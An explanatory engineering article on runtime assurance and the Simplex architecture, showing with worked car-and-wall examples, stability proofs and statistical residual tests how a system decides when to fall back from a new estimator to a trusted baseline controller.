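# Falling back to a trusted controller when a new estimator disagrees with it

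## What does it mean to fall back when a new estimator disagrees?

In control engineering, falling back means returning a machine to its established controller when a newer component may be putting it in danger. The newer component is often an estimator, which is software that turns sensor data into a number such as a distance, a speed or a forecast. Many recent estimators are neural networks. They tend to outperform older methods, but engineers can rarely prove how large their errors could be. Runtime assurance is the general term for guarding a running, unverified controller with a monitor and a backup. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, cars, spacecraft and factory equipment.

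### The control loop and the parts of a fallback system

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a car, an aircraft or a chemical process. Sensors measure the plant, an estimator turns the measurements into a number, and a controller turns the number into a command, such as a brake pressure or a valve opening. The command changes the plant, the sensors pick up the change, and the loop repeats, often many times a second.

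An estimator's error feeds back through this control loop. In conventional flight software for quadrotors (small aircraft with four rotors), the controller treats each estimate as correct, according to *Estimation-Aware Control on Quadrotor State Manifolds via Anisotropic Covariance Filtering* (2026). If the camera fails and the position estimate drifts, the controller corrects for a deviation that does not exist. Its abrupt motor commands drain the battery, shake the airframe and make the next estimate worse.

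A fallback system has two controllers and a decision module that selects, at each step, which controller's command reaches the plant. The baseline controller is the established one and uses its existing estimates. The advanced controller, which nobody relies on for safety, acts on the new estimator's output. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) call these the high-assurance and high-performance controllers, and other research groups call them the backup and primary controllers.

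In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) describes the Boeing 777's two flight controllers. One is a sophisticated controller written for the aircraft. The other is a secondary controller based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which by then had been in use for more than 25 years. The newer software flies the aircraft better over a wide range of conditions, but while it is in control, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight in which the 747 laws could keep it stable.

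The decision module also needs an estimate of the plant's state. If its safety check uses the new estimator's output, an error in that output corrupts the check that should catch it, a problem that a new controller does not raise. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects the plant only from faults in the advanced controller, and only while the baseline controller and decision module work correctly. It is therefore more cautious to keep the new estimate out of both the baseline controller and the decision module. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this restriction for driverless cars and derives conditions under which a safety monitor may use some learned outputs, such as lane positions, without losing its guarantee.

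### A car and a wall

Whether a moving machine is safe depends on more than its current position. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time, since braking at 5 m/s² would take about 200 metres.

The difference can be defined precisely using three sets of states, where a state is the car's distance d from the wall and its speed v towards the wall. The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the safety rules at this moment, which for the car means d ≥ 0, so it still includes the doomed car's state. An invariant set is a set of states that the plant, once inside, never leaves under a given controller. A parked car with the handbrake on is a trivial example. The recoverable set contains the states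 from which the baseline controller can keep the plant safe from then on, so it excludes the doomed car's state.

If the baseline controller simply brakes with constant deceleration b, a car moving at speed v stops in v²/(2b) metres. The recoverable set therefore contains every state in which the distance to the wall, d, is at least v²/(2b). This set is invariant under braking. As the car slows, d shrinks at the rate v, and so does the stopping distance, because its rate of change is v/b times the deceleration b. The margin therefore stays constant, and a car that begins braking with three metres to spare stops three metres from the wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) includes this property in its definition of a recoverable state, from which the baseline controller must lead only to other recoverable states.

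The recoverable set depends on the baseline controller. At 10 m/s, a controller that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5. From 11 metres away, only the first can stop the car in time. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest set that any controller could keep safe within the machine's physical limits. A real baseline's recoverable set is usually smaller, and engineers can only approximate it for anything more complicated than a car and a wall. If the approximation is too large, the guarantee fails. If it is too small, as Jäger and colleagues point out, the decision module switches to the baseline earlier than necessary and wastes the advanced controller's abilities.

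A car approaches a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres and two seconds to stop. We assume that it measures its speed exactly and that its brakes act at once. It has two estimators of its distance to the wall. The old one is wrong by at most 3 metres. The new one is usually more accurate but has no known error bound.

That bound makes the old estimator useful. When the estimator gives 13 metres, the wall is between 10 and 16 metres away, so a controller can plan for 10. This makes the car brake early, since at a reading of 13 it may have 16 metres, six more than it needs. The new estimator could avoid much of this early braking. But if it gives 22 metres and its typical error is 20 centimetres, neither figure guarantees a minimum distance to the wall this time.

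The direction of an error also matters. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is a design for detecting obstacles in front of driverless cars. The researchers observe that underestimating distances makes a car drive worse but does not cause collisions, while overestimates invalidate every safety decision based on them. No detector is free of overestimates, so the design requires a strict limit on their size and assumes that the maximum error is always present. In their tests, this maximum was 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance.

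### Three ways to compare

An estimator outputs a number, such as "22 metres", while a controller outputs a command, such as "brake", so we have to put them in the same terms before we can tell whether they disagree. There are three ways to do this: compare estimates of the same quantity, the commands they lead to, or the predicted consequences of those commands.

Comparing estimates is simplest when both sources report the same quantity. The difference between them is called the residual. If the old range estimate is 13 metres and the new one is 22, the residual is 9 metres, and as long as the old bound holds, the new estimate is at least 6 metres too high. When errors are random, deciding how large a residual should count is a statistical question. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (2026) points out that comparing several estimators' outputs scales poorly and needs more than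 one reliable estimator. Often the old system has no matching estimate. An old cruise control, for example, doesn't forecast what a pedestrian will do next, so a new estimator's forecast can't be compared with it.

Comparing commands avoids this problem, because both controllers must output the same kind of quantity, such as brake pressure. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi's 1995 report, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, which set out the fallback design discussed here, includes this comparison as an optional diagnostic. The outputs of a reference controller and a new one often correlate, most strongly when the plant is far from its target, because any reasonable algorithm will then push hard in the same direction. Close to the target, however, two good controllers can differ without either being at fault.

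The third approach is to predict where a command would take the plant and check whether the baseline controller could still recover from there. Sha explains that this is preferable because it may be impossible to determine whether a complex controller's command is correct, but the command is still safe to carry out if the resulting state can be shown to lie within the region where the simple controller keeps the plant stable. Phan (2019) calls a command an "unrecoverable action" if it would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the baseline controller cannot guarantee safety. The check needs a model of the plant and a trustworthy starting state. In the car, the starting state comes from the old range estimate and its 3-metre bound.

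Four situations show how the methods differ. Suppose the decision module acts every tenth of a second, and the car travels one metre in that time. The baseline controller brakes lightly when the reading is 30 metres or less, and fully when it is 13 metres or less. The advanced controller keeps the car's speed constant in all four situations.

| Old estimate | New estimate | Residual | Baseline command | Advanced command | Least possible distance after 0.1 s at constant speed |
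|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 49 m | 9 m | hold speed | hold speed | 36 m |
| 25 m | 26 m | 1 m | brake lightly | hold speed | 21 m |
| 13 m | 22 m | 9 m | brake fully | hold speed | 9 m |
| 13 m | 15 m | 2 m | brake fully | hold speed | 9 m |

A disagreement is material if it would change which action is safe or acceptable. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so only the two situations with an old estimate of 13 metres contain a material disagreement. The size of the residual doesn't reliably identify them, because a residual of nine metres is harmless when the wall is far away, while one of two metres matters when it is near. Comparing commands catches both dangerous cases but also raises an alarm at 25 metres, where either command would be acceptable. Comparing consequences flags only the two dangerous cases.

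A fallback does not prove that the new estimator has failed. When the estimates are 13 and 15 metres, the new one is well within the old one's error range and may be exactly right. The decision module should still fall back, because the old estimate does not rule out a wall 10 metres away.

Perception Simplex combines the methods. Its safety layer finds obstacles with a laser-based algorithm simple enough to analyze mathematically. For each obstacle, the software checks whether the learned system's detections cover it, which is a comparison of estimates. If they don't, it checks whether the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop, which is a comparison of consequences, and brakes only if they could.

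Bansal and colleagues tested the simple detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, automatic scoring marked 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the data and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into several pieces, which left no real misses. They then removed obstacles from the learned system's output in a simulator. At starting speeds below a calculated limit of 17.71 m/s (about 64 km/h), the car did exactly as well as one that braked from the start. This is good evidence for a narrow claim, since the scenes had clear weather and the proof covers only stationary obstacles above a minimum height. The designers also judged the doubtful cases themselves.

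### The upgrade paradox

The design came out of work on outdated computers rather than neural networks. In the early 1990s many factories and defence systems still ran on such computers because replacing them was too risky. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi worked on this problem at the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Their 1995 report describes a research department that improved a manufacturing process and demonstrated the result on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted the improvement because the technician who had written the control code was gone, the last attempt to change the code had brought the whole process down, and the line manager did not want another attempt.

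Engineers usually protected critical systems by running copies of the same software on several computers and following the majority. Voting can't catch design errors, because every copy has the same ones. It also produces what Sha and colleagues call the "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the two old ones outvote it whenever it differs, so the improvement never reaches the plant. If they upgrade two, the new software wins every vote, and any bug in it can affect the plant.

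They solved this by no longer requiring the outputs to match. They distinguish three forms of redundancy. Replication uses identical copies. Functional redundancy uses different programs that give the same output for the same input, such as two methods of solving a set of equations. Analytic redundancy allows the outputs to differ, as long as both components meet the same requirements. One of their examples is the oxygen mask in an airliner, which is analytically redundant to the pressurised cabin. It delivers the oxygen passengers need to stay alive, but is less comfortable than the cabin.

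The computers check whether the plant still behaves acceptably. The report divides the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those that bring damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. Safety requirements exclude the mishap states, while separate performance requirements cover things like response time. In the version with three computers, one leads and controls the plant while the others monitor it. If a majority detects that the leader has broken the requirements, another computer takes over within twice the longest sampling period after the violation becomes detectable. With sampling every tenth of a second, the takeover takes at most 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels two metres. This removes the paradox, because a single upgraded computer can lead and improve the control, but loses the lead if it breaks the requirements.

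The whole scheme was called the Simplex architecture. In one demonstration it balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it, while audience members edited the control software and planted bugs. Sha and colleagues reported that such changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied it to a vapour-deposition process used in making semiconductors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses Simplex as its basis for guarding learned controllers in operation.

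The right standard for a new estimator is that the car, acting on its estimates, always stays where the baseline controller could still stop it. The estimates are supposed to differ from the old ones, because otherwise there would be no reason to install the new estimator.

The 1995 report also describes how to bring a new unit into service while the plant keeps running, in four stages:

1. The system creates the new unit alongside the old one.
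2. The new unit receives live inputs and any stored state it needs, and begins to compute. Its output is "monitored but not used".
3. The system waits until that output has synchronised or settled to a stable point. A unit that takes over without the right state information can jolt the plant.
4. The system turns the old unit's output off and the new unit's on.

According to the report, the old unit can be deleted at that point, but a fallback system has to keep its baseline controller running, or at least ready to run.

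The monitored stage suits estimators particularly well because engineers can check a distance estimate even when the controller doesn't use it, whereas they can't observe what an unused command would have done to the plant. They can log the new estimates on thousands of approaches and compare them with the true distance, at no risk to the car. But the log covers only situations that the old controller brings about. If the baseline always brakes fully at a reading of 13 metres, the log will contain no approach in which the car is still doing 10 m/s at 11 metres from the wall. The advanced controller would produce such approaches, and in them an overestimate of two metres is enough to cause a crash.

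## When must control pass to the baseline to keep the system safe?

Testing a new estimator on logs cannot show that it is safe in situations that only the advanced controller would create, so the system also needs a safeguard during operation. The simplest safeguard is to check every output of the untrusted part before using it, which is enough for some tasks.

Sha gives the example of sorting a list. Bubble Sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct. A faster program, which Sha calls ComplexFastSort, is too complicated to prove correct, so a small verified program named "permute" controls its access to the list. ComplexFastSort can rearrange the items through "permute" but cannot change, add or delete any. "Permute" then reads through the result once to check that the items are in order. If they are not, or if ComplexFastSort takes too long, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The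 final list is always correct, even if a person sorts the items by hand in place of ComplexFastSort.

This works because a badly sorted list is easy to recognise and does no harm until someone uses it. A command to a car can't be checked the same way. Whether "hold speed" is correct depends on where the wall is and what the car will do next, and the system can't test the command first because the car moves as soon as the command takes effect. The system therefore has to judge the command by its predicted consequences. Sha's policy is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept every other command, even if it may be wrong.

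### The switching rule

Yang, Islam and colleagues turn this policy into a procedure in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. The decision module repeats the procedure at a fixed interval, called the decision period, and the command stays constant between repetitions.

1. The decision module reads the plant's state and the command that the advanced controller proposes.
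2. Using a model of the plant, it computes every state that the plant could reach under that command during the coming period. There may be many, because nobody can predict disturbances such as wind exactly.
3. It checks that none of these states is unsafe.
4. It checks that every state the plant could be in at the end of the period belongs to the recoverable set.
5. If both checks succeed, the advanced controller's command goes to the plant. If either fails, the baseline takes over at once.

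The check must cover the whole period until the next decision, because a water tank could overflow and drain back to an acceptable level before then. It must also detect states that are still safe but from which the baseline could not prevent a failure, such as a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour.

The decision module must switch to the baseline one period before the plant would leave the recoverable set, because the baseline might not be able to save a plant that has already left it. Yang and colleagues also require the prediction to take no longer than one decision period. Where that is impossible, engineers can divide the possible states into blocks, compute predictions for each block in advance and store them in a table. Looking up a prediction is quicker but makes the switching rule more cautious, since each entry has to cover the worst state in its block.

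### The car with a half-second period

Suppose the car from the previous section is again travelling at 10 m/s, but its decision module now acts only every half second. The module has no information about what the advanced controller will command, except that the car cannot accelerate by more than 2 m/s². If the baseline takes over, it brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops.

In the worst case, the car accelerates as hard as it can for the whole period:

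- It travels 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 metres.
- Its speed rises to 10 + 2 × 0.5 = 11 m/s.
- From that speed it needs 11² / (2 × 5) = 12.1 metres to stop.

The total is 17.35 metres. The advanced controller may keep control for another period only if the wall is certain to be at least that far away.

Now suppose the old estimate of the distance to the wall is 24 metres and the new one is 30. The old estimator is wrong by at most 3 metres, so the wall is at least 21 metres away and the advanced controller may continue. A little later, the old estimate is 19 metres and the new one is 25. The wall may now be only 16 metres away, so the system must revert to the baseline. The baseline needs 10 metres to stop the car, so the car stops at least 6 metres from the wall.

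The two estimates differ by 6 metres in both cases, so here too the size of the disagreement alone does not determine whether to fall back. The calculation does not use the new estimate, which affects only what the advanced controller proposes. If the old error bound holds, the new estimate is at least 3 metres too high in both cases, yet in the first the car can safely keep using it for another half second.

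The required distance depends heavily on the decision period and on what the decision module knows about the next command:

| Decision period | Distance needed if the command is "hold speed" | Distance needed if the command is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11.0 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 15.0 m | 17.35 m |
| 1 s | 20.0 m | 25.4 m |

With the old estimate at 19 metres, a decision module that could read the command "hold speed" would let the car continue, because 16 metres is more than 15. Yang and colleagues say more generally that reading the command makes the rule less conservative, but a module that cannot read it can still rely on worst-case limits.

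### Why the rule works

Under the Simplex safety theorem, if the plant starts in the recoverable set and the decision module follows the switching rule, the plant never enters an unsafe state, whatever the advanced controller commands.

The proof is by induction over the decision times. At the start, the plant is in the recoverable set by assumption. Now suppose that it is in the recoverable set at some later decision time, with the advanced controller in charge. There are two possibilities:

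- Both checks succeed. The plant then meets no unsafe state during the coming period and is in the recoverable set again at the end of it, so the same argument applies to the next decision.
- One of the checks fails. The baseline then takes over while the plant is still in the recoverable set and, by the definition of that set, keeps it safe from then on.

The plant is therefore safe in every period, even if the advanced controller or the estimator behind it is broken or malicious. This conclusion depends on four premises about everything else.

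The plant model has to include everything the plant might do. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², while the model still uses 5. With the old estimate at 21 metres, the wall is at least 18 metres away and the check succeeds. If the wall is exactly that far away and the car accelerates at the limit, it will have 12.75 metres left when the period ends but need 15.1 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about 4.4 m/s, or 16 km/h, even though every component has worked as designed.

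The state used by the decision module must have a bounded error. Yang and colleagues' proof assumes the sampled state is the true one, but no real sensor measures the state exactly. To allow for the error, the module can start its prediction from every state within the error bound. The true state is then among the starting points, so the true outcome is among the predicted ones, and the induction still holds. Subtracting 3 metres from the old estimate does this. If the speed reading could also be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the car would have to plan for 10.5 m/s and would need 18.7 metres instead of 17.35.

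The baseline has to work from every state in the supposed recoverable set, despite errors in its own estimates. A baseline that brakes the car until it stops meets this requirement easily because it no longer needs to measure the distance to the obstacle, whereas one that steers round the obstacle must keep measuring it. Some newer designs use further checks during operation instead of relying on the baseline to work.

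Finally, the untrusted parts must not be able to corrupt or delay the trusted ones. Sha treats these as two requirements, protection and timeliness. A correct decision module cannot keep the system safe if a fault elsewhere can overwrite its memory, or if the neural network takes up the processor when the baseline needs it. Simplex does not address hardware failures, which the Boeing 777 handles with redundant computers in addition to its two flight controllers.

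In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA proved a general version of the theorem in a form that a computer can check, using drones as examples. To apply their result to a new machine, an engineer has to prove three things. First, the machine starts safe, with either the monitored condition or a handover condition satisfied. Second, while the advanced controller runs between two checks, the machine stays safe, and if the monitored condition fails, the handover condition holds. Third, starting from the handover condition, the baseline keeps the machine safe for as long as the baseline runs. For the car, the monitored condition is that the wall is at least 17.35 metres away, and the handover condition is that the car can still stop.

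None of this requires describing how the advanced controller works internally. In one example, a drone must keep a minimum distance from another drone it is following. While working on the proof, the researchers discovered that they could complete it only if the interval between checks was no longer than the time the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

### Computing the recoverable set

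For the car, a formula for the stopping distance gives the whole recoverable set. Aircraft and pendulums have more variables, which influence one another, so engineers need a more general method. An early method for Simplex uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, rather like an energy, that never rises while the baseline is in control. The states whose number is below some limit form an invariant set, because the plant could leave it only if the number rose.

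Take a cart that has to stay within 1 metre of a target. Let x be its position relative to the target in metres and v its velocity in metres per second. The baseline accelerates the cart by −x − v, so it behaves like a spring that pulls the cart back combined with a damper that slows it down. One Lyapunov function for this system is

V = 1.5x² + xv + v².

Under the baseline, V changes at the rate −(x² + v²), so it falls unless the cart is at rest on the target. The highest limit on V that keeps every allowed state within 1 metre of the target is 1.25. The states with V ≤ 1.25 form an ellipse when velocity is plotted against position. If the cart is 0.9 metres out and moving back at 0.4 m/s, V is 1.015, so the state is inside the ellipse. If the cart is at the same position but moving outwards at the same speed, V is 1.735, and the decision module treats the state as unrecoverable.

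With more variables, the function takes the form xᵀPx, where x is the list of all the state variables and P is a matrix of coefficients. The ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. In 1999, Seto and Sha worked out how to find such an ellipsoid for an inverted pendulum. *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. The engineer supplies the limits that the plant must respect and two matrices, A and B, that describe the plant's motion. Under a command u, the state changes at the rate Ax + Bu. The method returns a baseline controller, u = Kx, and the matrix P, and the safe region is xᵀPx < 1.

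For V to fall under this baseline, P and K must satisfy

(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) < 0,

where "< 0" means that multiplying the matrix by any nonzero x on both sides gives a negative number. The difficulty is that the two unknowns, P and K, multiply each other. The standard solution is to search for Q = P⁻¹ and Z = KQ instead, which turns the condition into

AQ + QAᵀ + BZ + ZᵀBᵀ < 0.

No unknown now multiplies another, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality, which standard software solves reliably. The limits on position, speed and motor force also become conditions on Q and Z, so the software can search for the largest ellipsoid that fits within those limits. Seto, Ferreira and Marz later used such inequalities to design a baseline for landing an F-16 fighter automatically.

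Two recent papers extend this method. Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad (2025), in *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems*, compute an ellipsoid that stays invariant under any disturbance up to a fixed size. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, add a deadline for recovery by requiring V to shrink by a minimum fraction at every step. For example, V must fall by about 2.7% per step to reduce a deviation, measured by the square root of V, to a quarter of its size in 100 steps.

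Adhikary and Dey tested their controllers on simulated models of an aircraft's pitch and an inverted pendulum. The software took about 0.43 seconds to solve the design problem. It found usable pendulum controllers for deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds, but with a deadline of 1 second the safe regions were too small to be useful. A baseline that must recover faster can therefore guarantee recovery from fewer states. Both models are linear approximations. They include unbounded random noise, but the safety proofs leave it out, so the guarantee applies only to a noise-free version of each machine.

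Ellipsoids suit plants that behave almost linearly. For other plants, Yang and colleagues use a barrier certificate, a function that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increasing while the baseline is in control. The baseline therefore never takes the plant from a starting state to an unsafe one. The function can be a more complicated polynomial, so the region can have other shapes. The method also covers machines that switch between modes, such as a pump that turns on and off. The software that searches for these functions sometimes returns wrong answers because of rounding errors, so they check each result with a separate logic solver.

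All these methods tend to leave out states that the baseline could handle. For example, the cart at 0.9 metres, moving outwards at 0.4 m/s, lies outside the ellipse. A short simulation is enough to show that if the baseline takes over there, the cart goes no further than 0.967 metres, turns round and enters the ellipse after about half a second.

*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes how to make this kind of calculation during operation. Reachability analysis computes all the states the plant could reach, rather than one predicted path. The decision module uses it to work out where the plant could go if the advanced controller ran for one step and the baseline then took over. If every possible path enters the precomputed ellipsoid without passing through an unsafe state, the advanced controller may continue.

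The researchers proved that this combination remains safe and tested it on an inverted pendulum with a limited motor. The usable region was 227% larger than with the earlier approach, or more than three times the size. A limited motor favours the new method because the older ellipsoid must exclude any state where the baseline would command more force than the motor can produce. The journal version, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), describes the region only as "over twice as large". It also reports that the calculation ran in real time on small embedded processors, which nobody had demonstrated before.

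*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores its safety results, so it doesn't have to repeat the same calculation when the machine returns to the same states. The system starts with a small recoverable region. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the machine outside this region, the system tries to prove that the baseline would be safe from the new states too. If the proof succeeds, the system permanently adds those states to the region.

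Their smallest example has a single variable, which must stay between −3 and 8. The baseline sends it down when it is between 0 and 5, sends it up when it is between −5 and 0, and otherwise leaves its direction unchanged. The initial region runs from −1 to 2. When the advanced controller requests a move up to 4, the system proves that the baseline would bring the variable back down, and extends the region to 4. The proof fails for the next request, 6, because the baseline would leave the direction unchanged and let the variable climb past 8. The system then searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region. It finds "down, down" and adds this to the baseline. A second patch extends the region to 8, the upper limit.

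Of the two kinds of extension, a new proof shows that a state was already recoverable, whereas a patch makes it recoverable by changing the baseline. The whole design relies on that one controller, although each patch has to pass a proof before the system uses it.

Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a racing car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. On a desktop computer, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute, each extension took less than a second, and an ordinary switching test took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many extensions, and later laps needed about 40 each. If a proof takes too long, the baseline can take over while the computer finishes it for next time. Ten laps with patching took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, so the researchers recommend patching in a simulator before deployment.

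How often the baseline intervened depended on how many neighbouring states each proof included. Over 7.5 laps, the smallest setting led to 2,945 extensions and 123 interventions. A setting four times as large led to 803 extensions but 268 interventions, because a proof about a larger set of states fails more often. The simulated car could change speed instantly, so its recoverable region would not be valid for a real car.

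### The premises in working machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two physical systems that separate trusted parts from untrusted ones. Both use a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs the neural network on an ordinary version of Linux. The other contains the baseline, the decision module and the connection to the motors. The neural network has no direct access to the motors and instead receives measurements and sends proposed commands through a channel in shared memory.

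Their first system was an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm that received a new command every 4 milliseconds. The decision module also checks whether the network's latest reply is fresh, so a crash or delay triggers a fallback. In 10,000 measurements, the trip to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest trip left almost no time to spare, but a late reply reduces performance without making the system unsafe.

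A late decision module would be much more serious, and measuring running times alone cannot rule it out, because the next run may be slower than any before. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* therefore presents a version of reachability analysis with a guaranteed maximum running time. The lowest guaranteed maximum on a small Infineon processor was 32.861 milliseconds. That would be short enough for a car that decides every half second, but too long for a pendulum that needs a new command every 4 milliseconds.

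The pendulum's decision module checked only whether the current state was inside an ellipsoid and skipped the prediction step. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. They omitted it to save time, arguing that the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set and that no such failure occurred in their experiments. They also tested points on the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the baseline did not fail from any of them. This is reasonable evidence that the pendulum was safe, but the theorem does not cover this setup.

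The second system was a small rover driving along a corridor. Its decision module and its neural network both worked from laser distance measurements. The researchers defined three zones around the rover instead of computing a recoverable set. The outer two limited its speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s, and the innermost one made it stop. They set the limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within one 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones slowed the rover and it finished the course.

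Protection was weaker at the sides than at the front. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers made the side zones smaller to avoid constant false stops. Their justification was that the network could never command more than 1 m/s. But that limit was part of the untrusted component, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover did not crash in that test, but the justification for the smaller side zones no longer held.

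*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path on a pavement. The baseline steers towards a point 1 metre ahead. To estimate its recoverable set, the researchers simulated it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. From the states they accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. Rather than predict each command's effect, they subtracted 0.05 metres, the furthest the robot can travel in one control period, and set the limit for switching to the baseline at 0.631 metres.

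They then tested the design in simulation with a neural network whose training they had deliberately cut short. On a square track, the network alone strayed up to 2.753 metres from the path. With the fallback, the largest deviation was 0.936 metres, well above the 0.681 metres that the analysis had predicted. The robot met its safety requirement only because the 1-metre limit happened to leave enough room for this error. Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to the track's sharp corners, which the random paths had not included. A fully trained network with the same fallback exceeded the prediction only slightly, at 0.708 metres.

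## How large must a disagreement be before it counts?

The switching rule keeps the car safe without comparing the two estimates. But it requires a bound on the old estimator's error and a recoverable set, and many machines have neither. Even when both exist, a comparison can reveal a failing estimator while the car is still far from the wall. But two working estimators almost never agree exactly, so engineers have to decide how much disagreement is normal.

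### The residual test

Suppose tests have shown that the old estimator's errors have a standard deviation, or spread, of 1 metre, that the new one's have a spread of 0.5 metres, and that neither estimator reads high or low on average. Both estimate the same distance, so the true distance cancels when the decision module subtracts one estimate from the other. The residual is therefore the difference between the two errors. Its variance, which is the square of its spread, is

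σ² = σ_old² + σ_new² − 2ρ σ_old σ_new,

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. For independent errors the spread is √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 metres. A three-sigma test divides each residual by this spread and raises an alarm if the result is above 3 or below −3, which here means a difference of more than 3.35 metres.

The two estimators' errors are often correlated, since both may use the same camera or be less accurate in the same fog. With a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the spread of the residual falls to 0.67 metres and the threshold to 2.0 metres.

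Getting the correlation wrong leads to missed errors or false alarms. If engineers assume independent errors when ρ is really 0.8, their threshold of 3.35 metres is five times the true spread of the residual instead of three. A steady error of 2.5 metres in the new estimator then sets off the alarm in about 10% of tests, compared with 77% at the correct threshold. Assuming ρ is 0.8 when the errors are really independent produces about 2,600 false alarms an hour at ten tests a second. Even with the right correlation, no threshold can detect an error that shifts both estimates equally, because it cancels out of the residual.

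When the estimators report several quantities, such as distance and speed, the residual becomes a list of numbers r, and a matrix S takes the place of the variance:

S = P_old + P_new − C − Cᵀ.

P_old and P_new are the covariance matrices of the two estimators' errors, and C is the cross-covariance between them. The test statistic is d² = rᵀS⁻¹r. If the errors are Gaussian, d² has a chi-squared distribution that depends only on the number of quantities compared. A threshold of 9 reproduces the three-sigma test for one quantity, but two quantities need a threshold of 11.8 to keep the same false-alarm rate.

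The matrix matters because some combinations of residuals are more suspicious than others. Suppose the distance and speed residuals have a correlation of 0.5, so they usually err in the same direction. If both are two standard deviations too high, d² is 5.3 and there is no alarm. If the distance residual is two standard deviations too high and the speed residual is two too low, d² is 16 and the alarm goes off, although neither residual would have failed a three-sigma test alone.

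The same test works without a second estimator. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compare each sensor measurement with the prediction of a Kalman filter, a standard estimator that combines a model of the plant with past measurements. The expected spread of the difference then includes both the prediction's uncertainty and the sensor's noise. An old system that doesn't estimate the same quantity as the new one may still be able to predict what the new one should report.

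### False alarms and delay

A Gaussian error exceeds three standard deviations in only 0.27% of tests. But at ten tests a second, or 36,000 an hour, two healthy estimators would set off about 97 false alarms an hour. Real errors often include more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution predicts. If the residual followed a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of such errors, the same test would set off about 500 false alarms an hour. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) derives the false-alarm rate for other kinds of noise, but the calculation needs a model of that noise, which engineers rarely have for a neural network.

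Requiring several alarms in a row removes most false alarms, as long as successive errors are independent. With two in a row, the average time between false alarms is nearly four hours, and with three it is about 59 days. But requiring more alarms also delays detection. If the new estimator develops a steady error of 3.35 metres, each test has an even chance of detecting it, so the first alarm takes two tests on average. Getting three alarms in a row takes 14 tests on average, or 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 14 metres, 4 metres more than it needs to stop.

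A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, uses the evidence more efficiently because it adds up small deviations that would each pass unnoticed. At every step, the decision module updates a running total:

total = max(0, previous total + residual/σ − k).

The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit h, and a second total watches for errors in the other direction. The allowance k is half the error that the engineers most want to detect, measured in spreads. With k = 0.5, healthy residuals pull the total down by 0.5 per step on average, while a steady error of one spread pushes it up by 0.5. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation for the average number of healthy tests before a one-directional total raises a false alarm:

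(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166.

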